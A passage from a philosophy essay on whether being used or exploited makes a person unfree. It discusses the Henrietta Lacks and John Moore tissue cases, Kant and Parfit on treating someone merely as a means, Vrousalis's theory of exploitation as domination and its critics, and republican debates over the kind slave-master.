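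Lacks's tumour cells kept dividing. Gey named them HeLa and gave samples to other scientists without charge. Researchers soon used them to test Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, and companies began to breed and sell them. Rebecca Skloot reports in *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* (2010) that the family learned about the cells only in the 1970s, when scientists wanted blood from Lacks's children. Some of those children later had no health insurance. In 2013, after scientists had published the HeLa genome without consulting the family, the US National Institutes of Health agreed to restrict access to such data and gave relatives a role in reviewing requests for it.

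California's Supreme Court considered who owns cells like these in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). John Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 his doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen at the university's Los Angeles medical centre. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had already arranged to keep part of it for research. For the next seven years he had Moore travel from Seattle to give blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, telling him that his health required it. Golde and a colleague developed a cell line from Moore's white blood cells. The university patented it, and Golde obtained shares in a biotechnology company that wanted to develop it.

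The court decided only whether Moore could sue if his allegations were true. It held that he could sue Golde for failing to tell him about the research and the money, but that he had no claim to the cells as stolen property. The majority worried that scientists who used a sample in good faith would otherwise be liable for whatever someone else had done to get it. Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting, pointed out that a right to be told lets a patient refuse, but doesn't let him make a share of the profits a condition of agreeing.

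Lacks's estate has used a different legal argument, unjust enrichment, which concerns what the defendant has gained and shouldn't keep. The claimant therefore needn't show a loss of the same size. In October 2021, seventy years after Lacks's death, the estate sued the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific on this ground. Thermo Fisher replied that the estate had sued much too late. The two sides settled on confidential terms in August 2023. Days later the estate sued the drug company Ultragenyx, and in 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss that case. The estate also sued Novartis and Viatris that year.

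### Was Henrietta Lacks unfree?

Lacks lost very little negative freedom when the surgeon took the samples. The day after the operation, she could do the same things she could have done if he had taken nothing for Gey. She did lose the chance to refuse or to bargain over the tissue, because nobody told her there was anything to decide. Moore lost more, if his complaint was accurate. Golde steered him as well as using him, by misleading him about why he needed to travel and so getting him to make journeys he might have refused.

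In a republican analysis, Lacks was unfree because her doctors had unchecked power over her, and whether they used it to take her tissue hardly matters. She was poor, and Johns Hopkins was one of few hospitals nearby that would treat Black patients, whom it put in separate wards. Its doctors could take what they liked from such a patient during an operation, and she had no effective way to hold them to account. So they dominated her, in this respect at least. They also dominated the woman in the next bed, even if Gey never wanted a sample from her, because they had the same power over her, and the growth of Lacks's cells didn't make Lacks more dominated.

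Independence fits the surgeon's act better. The tissue was part of Lacks's body when he cut it, and he cut it for a purpose she hadn't authorized. The companies that sell HeLa cells today are harder to judge, because they have never touched her and their cells are distant descendants of the ones he removed. Whether they are using something of hers depends on whether people own tissue after it leaves their bodies. The California court mostly thought they don't. Valentini's objection applies fully here, because we must settle the property question before we can say whether the sales have anything to do with Lacks's independence.

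Zanitelli notices that Ripstein also uses a second idea of independence when he discusses poverty. A person can have an untouched body and secure legal rights but still lack this independence, because she has no food or place of her own and so needs someone else's permission for everything she does. By this standard, relying on one hospital for treatment she couldn't do without made Lacks less free even before the operation, whether or not the hospital used her.

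Nobody changed Lacks's values or talked her into anything. She agreed to treatment for her own reasons, and the surgeon never asked her whether he could take her cells for research. He bypassed her autonomy in the wide sense, which covers what others do to one's body, but did not interfere with it in the narrow sense, which concerns how she governed her own actions.

Lacks died in October 1951, and nearly all the profit came afterwards, when she had no actions left to restrict. She can't have kept growing less free for seventy years after her death, so being used can't have made her unfree in proportion to how much others used her. Yet many people think that the wrong did grow, or at least that the companies owe more because they have sold more. If they are right, something other than lost freedom must explain at least part of what is wrong with using someone.

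### Treating someone merely as a means

The most famous candidate is the rule in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. The rule allows us to use people as a means if we also treat them as ends. Anyone who posts a letter uses the postman, for example, and he uses his customers to earn a living. To apply the rule, we therefore need to know when someone is being used "merely" as a means.

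On Korsgaard's reading, the test is whether consent is possible. The surgeon fails it because Lacks couldn't have agreed to a plan not to ask her, though she might well have agreed to help cancer research. The nurse and the napping stranger fail for the same reason.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit says that we treat someone merely as a means if we use her and regard her as a mere tool, ignoring her well-being and moral claims and being ready to do to her whatever would best serve our purposes. We don't treat her this way if our concern for her, or our moral beliefs about her, would stop us at some important point. Whether we treat someone merely as a means therefore depends partly on what we would have done if it had suited us.

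Two of Parfit's examples show how different being treated merely as a means is from being unfree. A gangster buys coffee from a woman whom he regards as he would a vending machine. He would rob her if it were worth the trouble, but it isn't, so he pays. He treats her merely as a means, but she has made an ordinary sale and is as free as she was with her previous customer. In the other example, you and your child are trapped in a collapsing building with a stranger. You save your child by using the stranger's body as a shield, without her consent, which destroys her leg. You could then save yourself by using her again, which would destroy her other leg, but you think this would be wrong, so you let yourself die. The stranger has permanently lost many options. Yet Parfit says that you didn't treat her merely as a means, because your regard for her limited what you did, even when your life was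 at stake.

Parfit concluded that Kant's rule, taken in this way, doesn't reliably pick out wrong acts. The gangster's attitude is appalling, but he does nothing wrong by paying for his coffee. On Parfit's reading, the rule also fails to cover some users we might want to blame. Suppose the man in the hairnet took his precautions because he couldn't bear to upset you. Then he considered your well-being, and it's doubtful that he treated you merely as a means, but he still shouldn't have used your bed. Korsgaard's test explains that better. Parfit could appeal to a separate right not to have others use what is ours without our actual consent, and he did allow that people have such rights over their bodies. Either way, the explanation is about consent or respect, and it doesn't require the owner to have lost the ability to do anything.

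### Profiting from someone's presence

Warren Quinn's 1989 paper on the doctrine of double effect gives another account of what is special about using people. The traditional doctrine says that it is harder to justify harming people as a means to an end than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Quinn divided harm as a means into two kinds. In "opportunistic" agency, the agent harms people in order to benefit from their presence, like a bomber who kills civilians to terrify their government into surrender. In "eliminative" agency, the agent harms people in order to remove an obstacle they present. Quinn thought that opportunistic agency was harder to justify.

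A rough test is whether the agent would have been just as well off if the victim had never been there. The bomber would not, because he needs civilians to kill. But suppose potholers are trapped in a flooding cave because a companion is stuck in the only exit, and they blow him out with dynamite. They would have been better off if the exit had been empty.

The test also distinguishes Thomson's kidnappers from their victim. The Society could not have done without you, because it needed your kidneys. If you unplug yourself, you gain nothing from the violinist's presence and would have been better off never meeting him. Thomson insists that you may unplug yourself but may not slit his throat if he miraculously survives. You need only to get your body back, which does not require his death.

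We can apply Quinn's distinction to two cases with the same loss of freedom. One gang locks a woman in a cellar for nine months to sell her blood, and another locks a woman in an identical cellar for nine months to stop her from testifying against it. Both women lose the same options and live at the mercy of their captors. If Quinn is right, the first gang needs a stronger justification than the second, and the reason can't be that its prisoner is less free.

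Some people will doubt that Quinn is right about this pair. The witness has little reason to feel relieved that her captors merely wanted her out of the way, and anyone who has lost nine months may think the reason hardly matters. Quinn would reply that the first woman has also been made to serve a purpose she doesn't share, as if she were there for the gang's benefit. He thought that people we make suffer for our ends come under our control in a distinctive way. That is true of the woman in the cellar, whose captors keep her there so that they can go on drawing blood, but not of Lacks, since selling her cells gave nobody any power over her.

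Quinn's distinction also concerns harm, so it can't show by itself that harmless use is wrong. The driver who follows another car's taillights through the fog also benefits from the other driver's presence, and nobody blames him. Unlike the nurse, he takes nothing from the other driver's body and nothing she has a right to withhold. If the nurse had woken her patient and asked, the patient could have refused. But asking first doesn't always make the use acceptable. If a hospital had treated poor patients only if they signed away their tissue, Henrietta Lacks would have consented because she needed treatment and had almost nowhere else to go.

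## The rescuer at the pit: the argument that exploitation is domination

People who need something badly enough will agree to almost any terms, so their consent doesn't show that nobody has taken advantage of them. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) describes a man who finds a woman at the bottom of a pit. He could get her out easily and at hardly any cost, but he will do it only if she pays him a million euros or signs a contract to work in his sweatshop. She signs the contract. Vrousalis thinks this is exploitation if anything is.

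The rescuer didn't put the woman in the pit, and he hasn't lied to her. She would rather work in a sweatshop than stay where she is, so he has arguably done her no harm either. Vrousalis thinks that what the rescuer does is wrong because he dominates her in order to enrich himself, and that all economic exploitation is like this. If he is right, anyone who is economically exploited is also dominated, though he uses both "exploitation" and "domination" in his own way.

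### The definitions

On his general definition, A exploits B if they are in a systematic relationship in which A uses B's vulnerability to extract a net benefit from her. A needn't do this on purpose. If a poor man has to sell his one expensive coat to buy food, and a buyer who mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire offers very little for it, the buyer has exploited him without knowing it.

Vrousalis illustrates relational vulnerability with several people stuck at different depths in a pit with mudslides. The mud endangers the deepest most, whoever is above them. But if a man higher up has a rope, what happens to the woman below him also depends on whether he is willing to throw it, so she is vulnerable to him as well as to the mud. Someone is vulnerable to another person in this way whenever she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from that person, who is free to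 refuse.

Power over someone includes the ability to change her reason for doing what she would have done anyway. For example, a shop assistant who would have swept the floor because she likes it clean may now sweep it because her boss could sack her.

Vrousalis then restricts his argument to economic exploitation, partly because some other kinds of vulnerability, such as lovers' vulnerability to each other, are good. B is economically vulnerable to A if she is vulnerable to him because of her position relative to him in the ownership of labour power and the means of production, such as land and machines. A economically exploits her if he uses this vulnerability to appropriate her labour or what it produces. Skillman (2018), in *Asset Inequality, Economic Vulnerability and Relational Exploitation*, criticized this account and formalized a revised version of it in a bargaining model.

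The pit case doesn't quite fit the narrower definition, since the woman's trouble comes from where she is rather than what she owns. It serves as an analogy in which the rope stands for wealth. It is also unclear whether a chance meeting at a pit is a systematic relationship. The sweatshop contract would create one, but if the woman paid the million euros and never saw the man again, it is hard to see what would be systematic about their dealings.

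Finally, A dominates B if they stand in a systematic relationship in which he takes advantage of his power over her, or of the power of a group he belongs to, in a way that disrespects her. He can do this without exercising the power, like a playground bully whose classmates do what he wants before he asks. Vrousalis offers this as a sufficient condition, which leaves room for other kinds of domination. The republican definition requires only that someone hold arbitrary power, whether or not he takes advantage of it. Vrousalis didn't adopt that definition because he knew of no satisfactory account of what makes power arbitrary.

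### The derivation

With these definitions, the argument takes five steps.

1. A economically exploits B.
2. So A uses B's economic vulnerability to appropriate her labour.
3. So A uses B's economic vulnerability to enrich himself.
4. So A takes advantage of his power over B in a way that is disrespectful to her.
5. So A dominates B.

The second step restates the definition of economic exploitation, and the third adds that someone who gets the fruits of another person's labour gains materially. The fifth applies the definition of domination. The fourth step is the difficult one, and it combines two claims. The first claim is that to use someone's economic vulnerability is to take advantage of one's power over her. This is plausible, because a worker is economically vulnerable to an employer only if the employer owns something that gives him power over her.

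The second claim is that enriching oneself through someone's economic vulnerability is disrespectful to her. Vrousalis admits that he can't prove this directly, and says the same is true of most substantive moral claims. Instead he relies on our intuitions about examples such as *Germinal*, Émile Zola's novel about coal miners, and *Oliver Twist*. He thinks these stories appal us because the strong treat other people's weakness as a chance to get rich, which degrades the weak.

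He also tests for disrespect by imagining the parties discussing what they are doing and asking whether each could give his real reasons without having grounds for shame or guilt. The rescuer would have grounds for shame in telling the woman that he is charging a million euros because she can't get out without him.

But suppose he asked for fifty euros for ten minutes' work. He would still be profiting from the fact that nobody else was there to help, and many people would find this a little mean without thinking he had degraded her. So it seems to matter how much he demands, as well as why he can demand it. This supports the view that exploitation is fundamentally about unfair terms. The economist Roberto Veneziani suggested to Vrousalis that if exploitation is taking unfair advantage and disrespect is one kind of unfairness, then domination could be a special case of exploitation, rather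 than the other way round.

### Exploiting someone who could say no

Many Marxists have thought that exploitation requires force. On one influential definition, A exploits B if A extracts forced, unpaid, surplus labour from B. Vrousalis objects that welfare states force taxpayers to give some of the product of their labour to people who are ill or disabled, and nobody thinks those people exploit the taxpayers. He also thinks that exploitation can happen without force. To show this, he adapts a case from the economist John Roemer to a world in which everyone has a basic income.

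Here is the case with some numbers filled in. A and B each own a plot of land. If they do nothing, each gets ten loaves of bread a day, which is enough for a decent life. But A's land is far more productive than B's when someone works on it. A offers to work two hours on his own land and give B the ten loaves he makes, to replace the ten she would otherwise have had. In return, B would work twelve hours on A's land, make a hundred loaves and keep fifteen.

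| | Without the deal | With the deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | No work, 10 loaves | 2 hours' work, 85 loaves |
| **B** | No work, 10 loaves | 12 hours' work, 25 loaves |

Suppose that B would be willing to work twelve hours for eight extra loaves. Nothing forces her to accept A's offer, but she does, because she gets fifteen extra and is better off. A eats eighty-five of the hundred loaves she made, and those eighty-five took her a little over ten hours. She gets what A made in two hours. Vrousalis concludes that A exploits her, because owning the better land lets him live largely off her work. He also concludes that capitalism could be exploitative even if everyone had a basic income.

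B's deal is certainly lopsided, but it is much less obviously degrading. If she turns it down, she still lives decently without working. Someone who feels that A was greedy but not disrespectful can accept the first three steps of the derivation and reject the fourth.

*How exploiters dominate* (Vrousalis 2019) has a better example of someone who is exploited without being needy. Mark Zuckerberg knows a secret about Bill Gates and is morally free to reveal it or keep it. He offers to keep it if Gates mows his lawn for a year, and Gates grudgingly agrees. This seems demeaning, however rich Gates is. But Zuckerberg can make Gates worse off than he is now, whereas A can only withdraw an offer and leave B as she was. So the example shows that a person needn't be poor to be exploited, but it doesn't show that A exploits B.

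### One employer among many

Even if workers as a group are at the mercy of employers as a group, an individual worker can often leave one employer for another, so it may seem that her own employer doesn't dominate her. Vrousalis answers with a story about three thugs who threaten a man. Everyone knows that they could beat him up together but that none of them could do it alone. One thug demands the man's money, gets it, and runs off without sharing it. He couldn't have done this without the other two, but he still dominated the man, because he took advantage of the gang's power.

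An individual employer may likewise have little power over workers by himself, but he can take advantage of the fact that people without property have to work for somebody. Vrousalis says a class can dominate in this way only if its members have common interests and some way to stop one another from acting against the group. He thinks the state naturally provides this under capitalism.

Unlike the thugs, employers also compete with each other. If the second thug had offered to protect the man for half of what the first was demanding, the gang would have had much less power over him. Roemer thought that one agent in a market has power over another only if competition is imperfect, but that capitalists could exploit workers even under perfect competition. If he was right on both points, exploitation doesn't entail domination.

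The 2019 version of the pit case suggests a reply. Two people find the woman. One offers to pull her out if she works for him for two dollars a day for the rest of her life, and the other offers one dollar. She can turn either down, and she gets the better wage, but she still has to spend her life serving someone. This is convincing as long as rescuers are scarce. If a hundred people with ropes competed to rescue her, the price should fall to about what it costs to throw a rope, and none would have much power over her. Vrousalis would say that workers never reach that position, because even in a competitive market those who own no means of production must sell their labour to those who do.

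### Unjust shares, unfair terms and neglected duties

Roemer and the philosopher G. A. Cohen held that exploitation arises from an unjust distribution of property. Roemer's example has two producers, Robinson, who has a lot of capital, and Friday, who has little. If they don't trade, Robinson must work eight hours to meet his needs and Friday must work sixteen. If they trade goods, Robinson works four hours and Friday twelve. Each saves four hours, and neither gives the other orders, but Roemer thinks Robinson exploits Friday. His test is to imagine Friday leaving with an equal share of the capital. Friday would then be better off than he is now, and Robinson would be worse off. The test also requires that Robinson be worse off if Friday leaves with only what he already owns. Without this condition, people who never dealt with each other could count as exploiter and exploited.

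On this view, we should object to the distribution of property, and exploitation is at most a symptom of it. Vrousalis replies that exploitation can occur even if everyone has a just share. The woman in the pit may have declined cheap insurance against falling into pits. Or the pit may be a giant ice cream cone, and she is at the bottom because she ate all the ice cream. Roemer and Cohen were luck egalitarians, who think that inequalities are just if they reflect people's own choices or faults. They would have to say that the distribution between her and her rescuer is not unjust, but he still seems to exploit her.

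The fable of the ant and the grasshopper illustrates the same point. Ant worked all summer while Grasshopper sang, and now Grasshopper needs shelter. If Ant does nothing, Ant's welfare is 10 and Grasshopper's is 1. If Ant takes Grasshopper in on condition that he signs a sweatshop contract, the figures are 12 and 2. If Ant takes him in for nothing, they are 10 and 3. Vrousalis claims that the sweatshop is morally worse than free shelter, even though Grasshopper has only himself to blame. This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks Ant may leave Grasshopper outside, because the sweatshop is better for both of them than no help. Vrousalis avoids the puzzle by claiming only that if Ant decides to help, he mustn't do it through a sweatshop contract.

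Alan Wertheimer thought exploitation was wrong because it was unfair. In a review of his book *Exploitation*, Gorr (1998) quotes his view that people ordinarily call someone an exploiter if they get "unfair and undeserved benefits" from dealing with others. Wertheimer also distinguished whether a deal is exploitative from whether to allow it. He thought there was a strong presumption in favour of permitting exploitative deals that benefit both sides. Richard Arneson also holds that exploitation is unfair advantage-taking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that this means there will be as many competing conceptions of exploitation as there are theories of what people owe each other.

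Allen Wood and Robert Goodin, like Vrousalis, start from vulnerability. Goodin thinks that exploiters violate a duty to protect the vulnerable. Vrousalis objects that one can protect people by exploiting them. If a killer is looking for you and I can save you only by employing you in my sweatshop, then I have protected you, but I have also exploited you. (Goodin could answer that I protected you from the killer and not from me.)

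Wood's definition doesn't require the exploiter to be the stronger party. He thinks servants can exploit their masters, for instance by pilfering from them. Vrousalis suggests we might see pilfering as resistance, but his main reply is that power varies with time and place. David had power over Goliath for a moment, although Goliath was generally more powerful. Similarly, a servant may dominate his master on a particular occasion. This reply preserves the claim that exploiters dominate, but it means knowing who exploited whom on one occasion won't tell us who is dominant overall.

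### Arneson's objections

By 2019 Vrousalis had a new account of domination. A dominates B if he gets her to treat his power over her as her reason for doing what he wants. When a doctor prescribes a medicine and all goes well, the patient takes it because it will make her better. The doctor has power over her, but that isn't why she takes it. A highwayman's victim hands over his money because of the gun. Domination becomes economic exploitation if B also does more work for A than A does for B.

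This second condition has odd results, as Vrousalis recognizes. A billionaire offers a woman on the median wage a million dollars to sleep with him. Vrousalis estimates that a million dollars represents about 14,000 hours of average American labour, and she gives eight hours in return. So the billionaire dominates her but perhaps doesn't exploit her, unless he got the million by exploiting other people.

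Arneson objected to the domination view with several cases, three of them especially useful. In the first, the only surgeon in a remote region finds that a patient has a cancer that will soon kill him. He would give her everything he owns for the operation, but she charges a modest, "better than fair" fee. She makes a good living out of people in his position, yet Arneson sees nothing exploitative in that.

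*Exploitation as Domination* (Vrousalis 2016), a reply to Arneson, distinguishes Vrousalis's view from Wood's. In 2019, Vrousalis argued that the surgeon is a problem only for Wood's view. She takes advantage of a vulnerability but doesn't obviously treat her patient as a servant. However, the patient and the woman in the pit pay for much the same reason, which is that the only person who can help won't do it for nothing. The most obvious difference is the price. Vrousalis could say that an operation takes real work, so the surgeon may be getting no more labour than she gives. That would explain why she isn't exploiting her patient, but not why she isn't dominating him.

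Arneson's second case is about a married couple. While the wife is unemployed and in a weak bargaining position, the husband insists on watching horror films. Then she gets a good job, he loses his steady income, and she makes him watch romantic comedies. Arneson thinks the wife is only evening things up. Vrousalis compares them to a couple who take turns at being each other's slave, one on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays. That arrangement is perfectly even but still objectionable. Whether the comparison is apt, though, depends on how the wife gets her way. She may well dominate her husband if she threatens to throw him out, but not if she just points out that he chose the last twenty films.

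In the third case, farmers take turns standing guard at night, and some shirk because they know the others will carry on without them. Arneson says the shirkers exploit the other farmers without having any power over them, so exploitation doesn't require domination. Vrousalis thinks the shirkers are unfair but not exploitative. He thinks it would be different if the guards lived at the edge of the village, where bandits do most of their damage. The others would then have power over the guards, because refusing to help could do them serious harm. He also imagines a refugee who crosses a river hidden under the sails of a boat that someone else is rowing. She takes advantage of the rower, perhaps unfairly, but it would be strange to say she exploits him.

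This last dispute is partly verbal. Vrousalis even offers to let Arneson keep the word "exploitation" and to call his own concept "shmexploitation". But he insists that turning someone into one's servant is a distinct wrong, which we miss if we ask only whether the terms were fair. He objects that Arneson's view makes exploitation just another name for unfairness and is too lenient on people who exploit the imprudent. Arneson does think that Ant may charge Grasshopper a very high price for food, provided that Ant still ends up with less than he deserves compared with Grasshopper. Anyone shocked by that has a reason to prefer the domination view. But Arneson's surgeon case suggests that we can't tell who has become a servant without some idea of a fair price, and Arneson admits that he has no principle for determining what makes an exchange fair.

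### From disrespect to control over labour

In *Exploitation as Domination*, Vrousalis (2022) calls exploitation "a dividend of servitude" and no longer relies on the claim that exploiters are disrespectful. On his account, A subjects B to servitude if he has unilateral control over her capacity to work, which means that he has a say over what work she does, how hard or for how long, and she has no such say over his. A can have this control even when he is not directing her.

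Barn (2023), in *Exploitation and Domination in Application*, quotes the book's central principle, the Non-Servitude Proviso: when people have to cooperate under a division of labour, none of them should have unilateral control over another's labour capacity without some special justification. Suppose that omelettes are the only food and other people own all the eggs. I can then cook only with their permission. Even if they gave me more of the omelettes, I would still be cooking on their terms.

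This version depends on who makes the decisions, not on a feeling that a particular deal is degrading. It covers only people who have to cooperate, so it doesn't settle the case of the two plots. Although A presumably decides what B does on his land for twelve hours, B has enough to live on and doesn't have to work there. Cicerchia (2023), in a review of *Exploitation as Domination*, reports that Vrousalis still denies that a basic income would eliminate exploitation. To defend that, he needs to explain in what sense people with a decent income have to cooperate.

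The new account also distinguishes exploiting people from profiting from them. Workers in rich countries may benefit from cheap labour in poor ones, but they don't decide how anyone there works, so Vrousalis denies that they necessarily exploit those workers. Cicerchia welcomes this distinction and the book's return to capitalism as a whole, after decades in which philosophers wrote mostly about organ sales, surrogacy and sweatshops. But she objects that the book has no theory of class conflict, so it doesn't explain how exploitation would end or who would end it.

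Barn thinks that the theory works well for capitalist employment and badly elsewhere. Vrousalis says that commercial surrogacy is exploitative because other people control the surrogate's reproductive capacity and she does unreciprocated work for them. Barn replies that, like the egg owners, the surrogate has what the infertile couple need and don't own. They can have a child only with her permission, so the theory seems to imply that she dominates them. That seems wrong, since many surrogates are poor women who agree to unfair contracts. Barn adds that the theory may make every pregnancy exploitative, because the other parent gets a child without doing comparable work, and the foetus can't "pay its way".

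The surrogate example shows that owning something other people want isn't enough to put them at your mercy. That also depends on how badly each side needs the deal, and a poor surrogate may need the money more urgently than the couple need a child. If that is the right answer to Barn, the theory has to keep vulnerability alongside control.

### Taking without asking

In the 2013 argument, A must take advantage of his power over B, and this power is the ability to get her to do something for a reason. The night nurse didn't get her patient to do anything. She may well have power over patients who are awake, but she took advantage of this one being asleep. She gained by using a vulnerability, so she may be an exploiter on the general definition, if one night with a patient counts as a systematic relationship. But we can't infer from this that she used power over her patient, so the argument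 gives us no reason to say that she dominated the patient. The same is true of the surgeon who cut out Henrietta Lacks's cells without asking.

In 2019 Vrousalis said that selling blood or a kidney could be exploitative, although the seller gives up no labour. But the book, as Barn quotes it, counts the body's production of blood and kidneys as labour. This change affects what an exploiter can take, but not how he must get it. A poor man who sells his blood decides to do so, perhaps because the buyer is wealthy, whereas the sleeping patient makes no decision.

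The patient's bone marrow must now work harder to replace the blood, but that doesn't show that the nurse has controlled the patient's labour. The book is concerned with labour as part of a person's ability to set and pursue her own ends, and bone marrow isn't pursuing any end that the patient has set. A better way to include the nurse would be to widen the definition of power over B to cover being able to do things to B as well as being able to get B to act. But a mugger has that kind of power too, which makes it harder to maintain, as Vrousalis wants to, that robbing people isn't in itself exploiting them.

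Cases of deception are less clear. According to John Moore's complaint, his doctor got him to make journeys by telling him that his health required them. That fits the 2013 definition of power, because the doctor gave Moore a reason he wouldn't otherwise have had. It fits the 2019 account of domination less well, because that account requires the dominated person to respond to power as such, and Moore thought he was travelling for his health. Any theory with this requirement will have trouble with cases where the powerful person hides their power.

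### Exploited, so unfree?

In a note to the 2013 paper, Vrousalis denies that domination is a form of unfreedom, because someone can be dominated and still have more options than before, and therefore more freedom. The woman who signs the sweatshop contract can at least leave the pit. He adds that if domination were a kind of unfreedom, it would be hard to distinguish from wrongful coercion. So even if the 2013 argument succeeds, it shows that exploited workers are dominated in his sense, not that they are unfree.

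The argument needs another premise to show that exploited people are unfree. Pettit's claim that freedom is the absence of domination isn't enough without further argument, because by domination he means arbitrary power to interfere, while Vrousalis means disrespectful use of power. It isn't obvious that a man who refuses to throw a rope is interfering with anybody.

Vrousalis has since described exploitation in terms of freedom himself. In 2019 he wrote that the highwayman makes his dealings with his victim unfree because he stops the victim from acting on reasons unrelated to the gun. The book offers several possible premises, including the Kantian premise that A makes B unfree by subjecting her ability to set and pursue ends to his own. In the podcast episode *Exploitation and the Theory of Domination w/ Prof. Nicholas Vrousalis*, Cicerchia, Glyn-Williams and colleagues introduce the book's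 thesis as one about domination "and thus freedom".

The Kantian premise is easy to accept for the highwayman, who takes away a choice his victim already had, to ride on and keep his money. The rescuer is different, because the woman couldn't leave the pit before he came. He has given her an option she wouldn't have had if nobody had come, but compared with pulling her out for nothing, he has attached a terrible condition to her freedom. A defender of negative freedom will probably compare her position with having no rescuer and say that she is freer than she was. We can insist on the comparison with an unconditional rescue only if we say that she was already entitled to the rope.

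Her situation after she climbs out is easier to judge, and it depends on which of his two demands she met. If she paid him a million euros, she may be ruined, but he has no further power over her. If she signed the contract and the courts will enforce it, she has to work in his sweatshop and do as he says.

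## The kind master: power over someone who is not used

Suppose the rescuer at the pit keeps the signed contract but never asks the woman to work. He gets nothing out of her, but he can send for her whenever he likes. Republicans use a purer example of this sort of power, the slave with a kind master.

A man inherits a slave. The law lets him work her, whip her or sell her, and the sheriff will bring her back if she runs away. But he leaves her alone. She lives in a cottage at the edge of his land, grows her own food and hardly ever sees him. He pays a yearly tax on her, so owning her makes him slightly poorer. Real slave-owners didn't necessarily benefit overall from owning slaves either, as Lovett and Pettit (2019) point out in *Preserving Republican Freedom*.

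This master neither uses the woman as a resource nor directs her. Republican theorists say that he still dominates her, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity in the same way.

### Pettit's and Lovett's definitions

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* starts from Pettit's 1997 definition, under which one person dominates another to the extent that he has (1) the capacity to interfere, (2) on an arbitrary basis, (3) in choices that the other could make.

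The kind master has the capacity to interfere in the woman's life, because he could have her whipped this afternoon, and not wanting to doesn't make him less able to. His power is arbitrary, because he considers her interests only by choice and nobody can make him do so. His power also covers nearly everything she might decide, including where she lives, whom she marries and what she says about him.

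A person with power over one trivial choice hardly seems to be a master, so the range of choices matters. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) distinguishes dominating a choice from dominating a person. A neighbour who could decide only the colour of the woman's front door would dominate that choice. To be free as a person, she needs adequate protection, equal to everyone else's, in her basic liberties. These are choices that are important for living well in her society and that everybody can enjoy at once, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. Pettit's rough test of adequate protection is whether she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The slave has such a reason even if she is too brave, or too used to her master's kindness, to feel afraid.

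Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", as Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. The kind master's power is uncontrolled as well as arbitrary, since the woman, unlike Andrea with her cupboard key, has no say in how he uses it. The new word also avoids a misunderstanding, because "arbitrary interference" sounds like unjustified interference, which this master would never commit. Republicans object that nothing checks his power, however well he would use it.

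*A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (Lovett 2010) makes two further conditions explicit. The weaker party must depend on the relationship, meaning she would lose a lot by leaving it, and the stronger party must have more power over her than she has over him. The slave depends on her master because the sheriff would hunt her down if she left. If she could safely cross a nearby border, she would depend on her master less, and he would dominate her less.

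The two accounts can disagree when a master's power has limits. Suppose courts enforce a strict code that specifies exactly what masters may demand and how they may punish, but slaves had no part in writing it. Lovett has to say that the code reduces the domination, even if its rules are cruel. Pettit can say that the slaves are still under a power they don't control. Both accounts still count the kind master as dominating his slaves, because his power has no such limits.

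Pettit adds that a dominator must know about his power, although the person he dominates need not. If the man hasn't yet heard about his inheritance, he doesn't dominate the woman until he reads the lawyer's letter. From then on he dominates her, even if she wrongly believes that her last owner freed her.

The master neither gains anything from the woman nor means to, so there can be domination without exploitation. Even if Vrousalis is right that every exploiter dominates, exploitation and domination can't be the same thing. His 2013 definition of domination doesn't cover this master, though, because it requires taking advantage of one's power. Whether the woman is unfree is harder to settle, because it depends on whether domination is a kind of unfreedom.

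### How likely is he to interfere?

If freedom is the absence of interference, the woman seems to be largely free, which many people find hard to believe. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who both defend negative freedom, think this is a misunderstanding of their view. They measure a person's freedom by what others would do if she tried to act in various ways, including ways she never tries.

Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, explain how this works. First, we have to look at combinations of actions. A slave who stays out of trouble by flattering her master can speak her mind today or go for a walk tomorrow, but perhaps not both, because he would lock her up for speaking her mind. Joel Feinberg compared a person's liberties to railway lines, where one track leads to many more junctions and another leads into a siding. Second, we have to weigh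 each possible interference by how probable it would be if she tried the action. A master's kindness might not last, and he might be replaced by someone worse.

These risks can add up. If the woman has a one in a hundred chance each year of passing to a cruel owner, her chance of doing so within forty years is about one in three. In *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Tom's first master is fond of him but sells him to pay a debt. So a believer in negative freedom can say that a kind master's slave is much less free than her neighbours, without mentioning domination.

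If freedom depended on how likely a master was to interfere, a slave could make herself freer by ingratiating herself with him. Pettit thinks this is the wrong result, because nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful". Carter and Kramer can answer that a flatterer has given up every combination of actions that includes not flattering. This is a good answer if she has to keep flattering him, but it doesn't apply to a master who is kind by nature and needs no flattery.

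Kramer imagines a giant who could crush everyone nearby but spends his days foraging and meditating. He says that the giant dominates these people but that they are no less free for it. Republicans call them unfree. Carter and Shnayderman report the liberal answer that a person so safe under another's power is hardly realistic, and that if she did exist, her life would contain none of the insecurity and fear that make us want to call her unfree.

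Pettit distinguishes the concern that someone is likely to interfere, which fades as the probability falls, from the concern that someone has the power to interfere, which remains however unlikely he is to use it. He might say that I can't be indifferent to someone holding a loaded gun to my head merely because that person has excellent character. But Carter and Kramer could agree that power of this kind is objectionable and still deny that it reduces freedom. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, says that their quarrel with republicans was about what freedom means, not which policies are acceptable.

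Jonah Goldwater defends negative freedom differently, by arguing that the cases that supposedly show unfreedom without interference do contain interference. If the woman in the cottage can't own her home, sue a trader who cheats her or travel without a pass, the state is interfering with her every day, whatever her master does. Much of our feeling that she is unfree may come from these restrictions. To test the republican claim fairly, we have to imagine that she has all the rights of a citizen except protection from one man. She would then be far freer than any real slave, but we may still hesitate to call her free while he can take away her other rights.

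### Could any group of people dominate you?

Simpson thinks the republican view proves too much. He imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. In one version, the first master wants to interfere, and the other two are too kind to join in. In another, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the masters dominate the slave in both versions, because he is safe only as long as enough of them remain kind.

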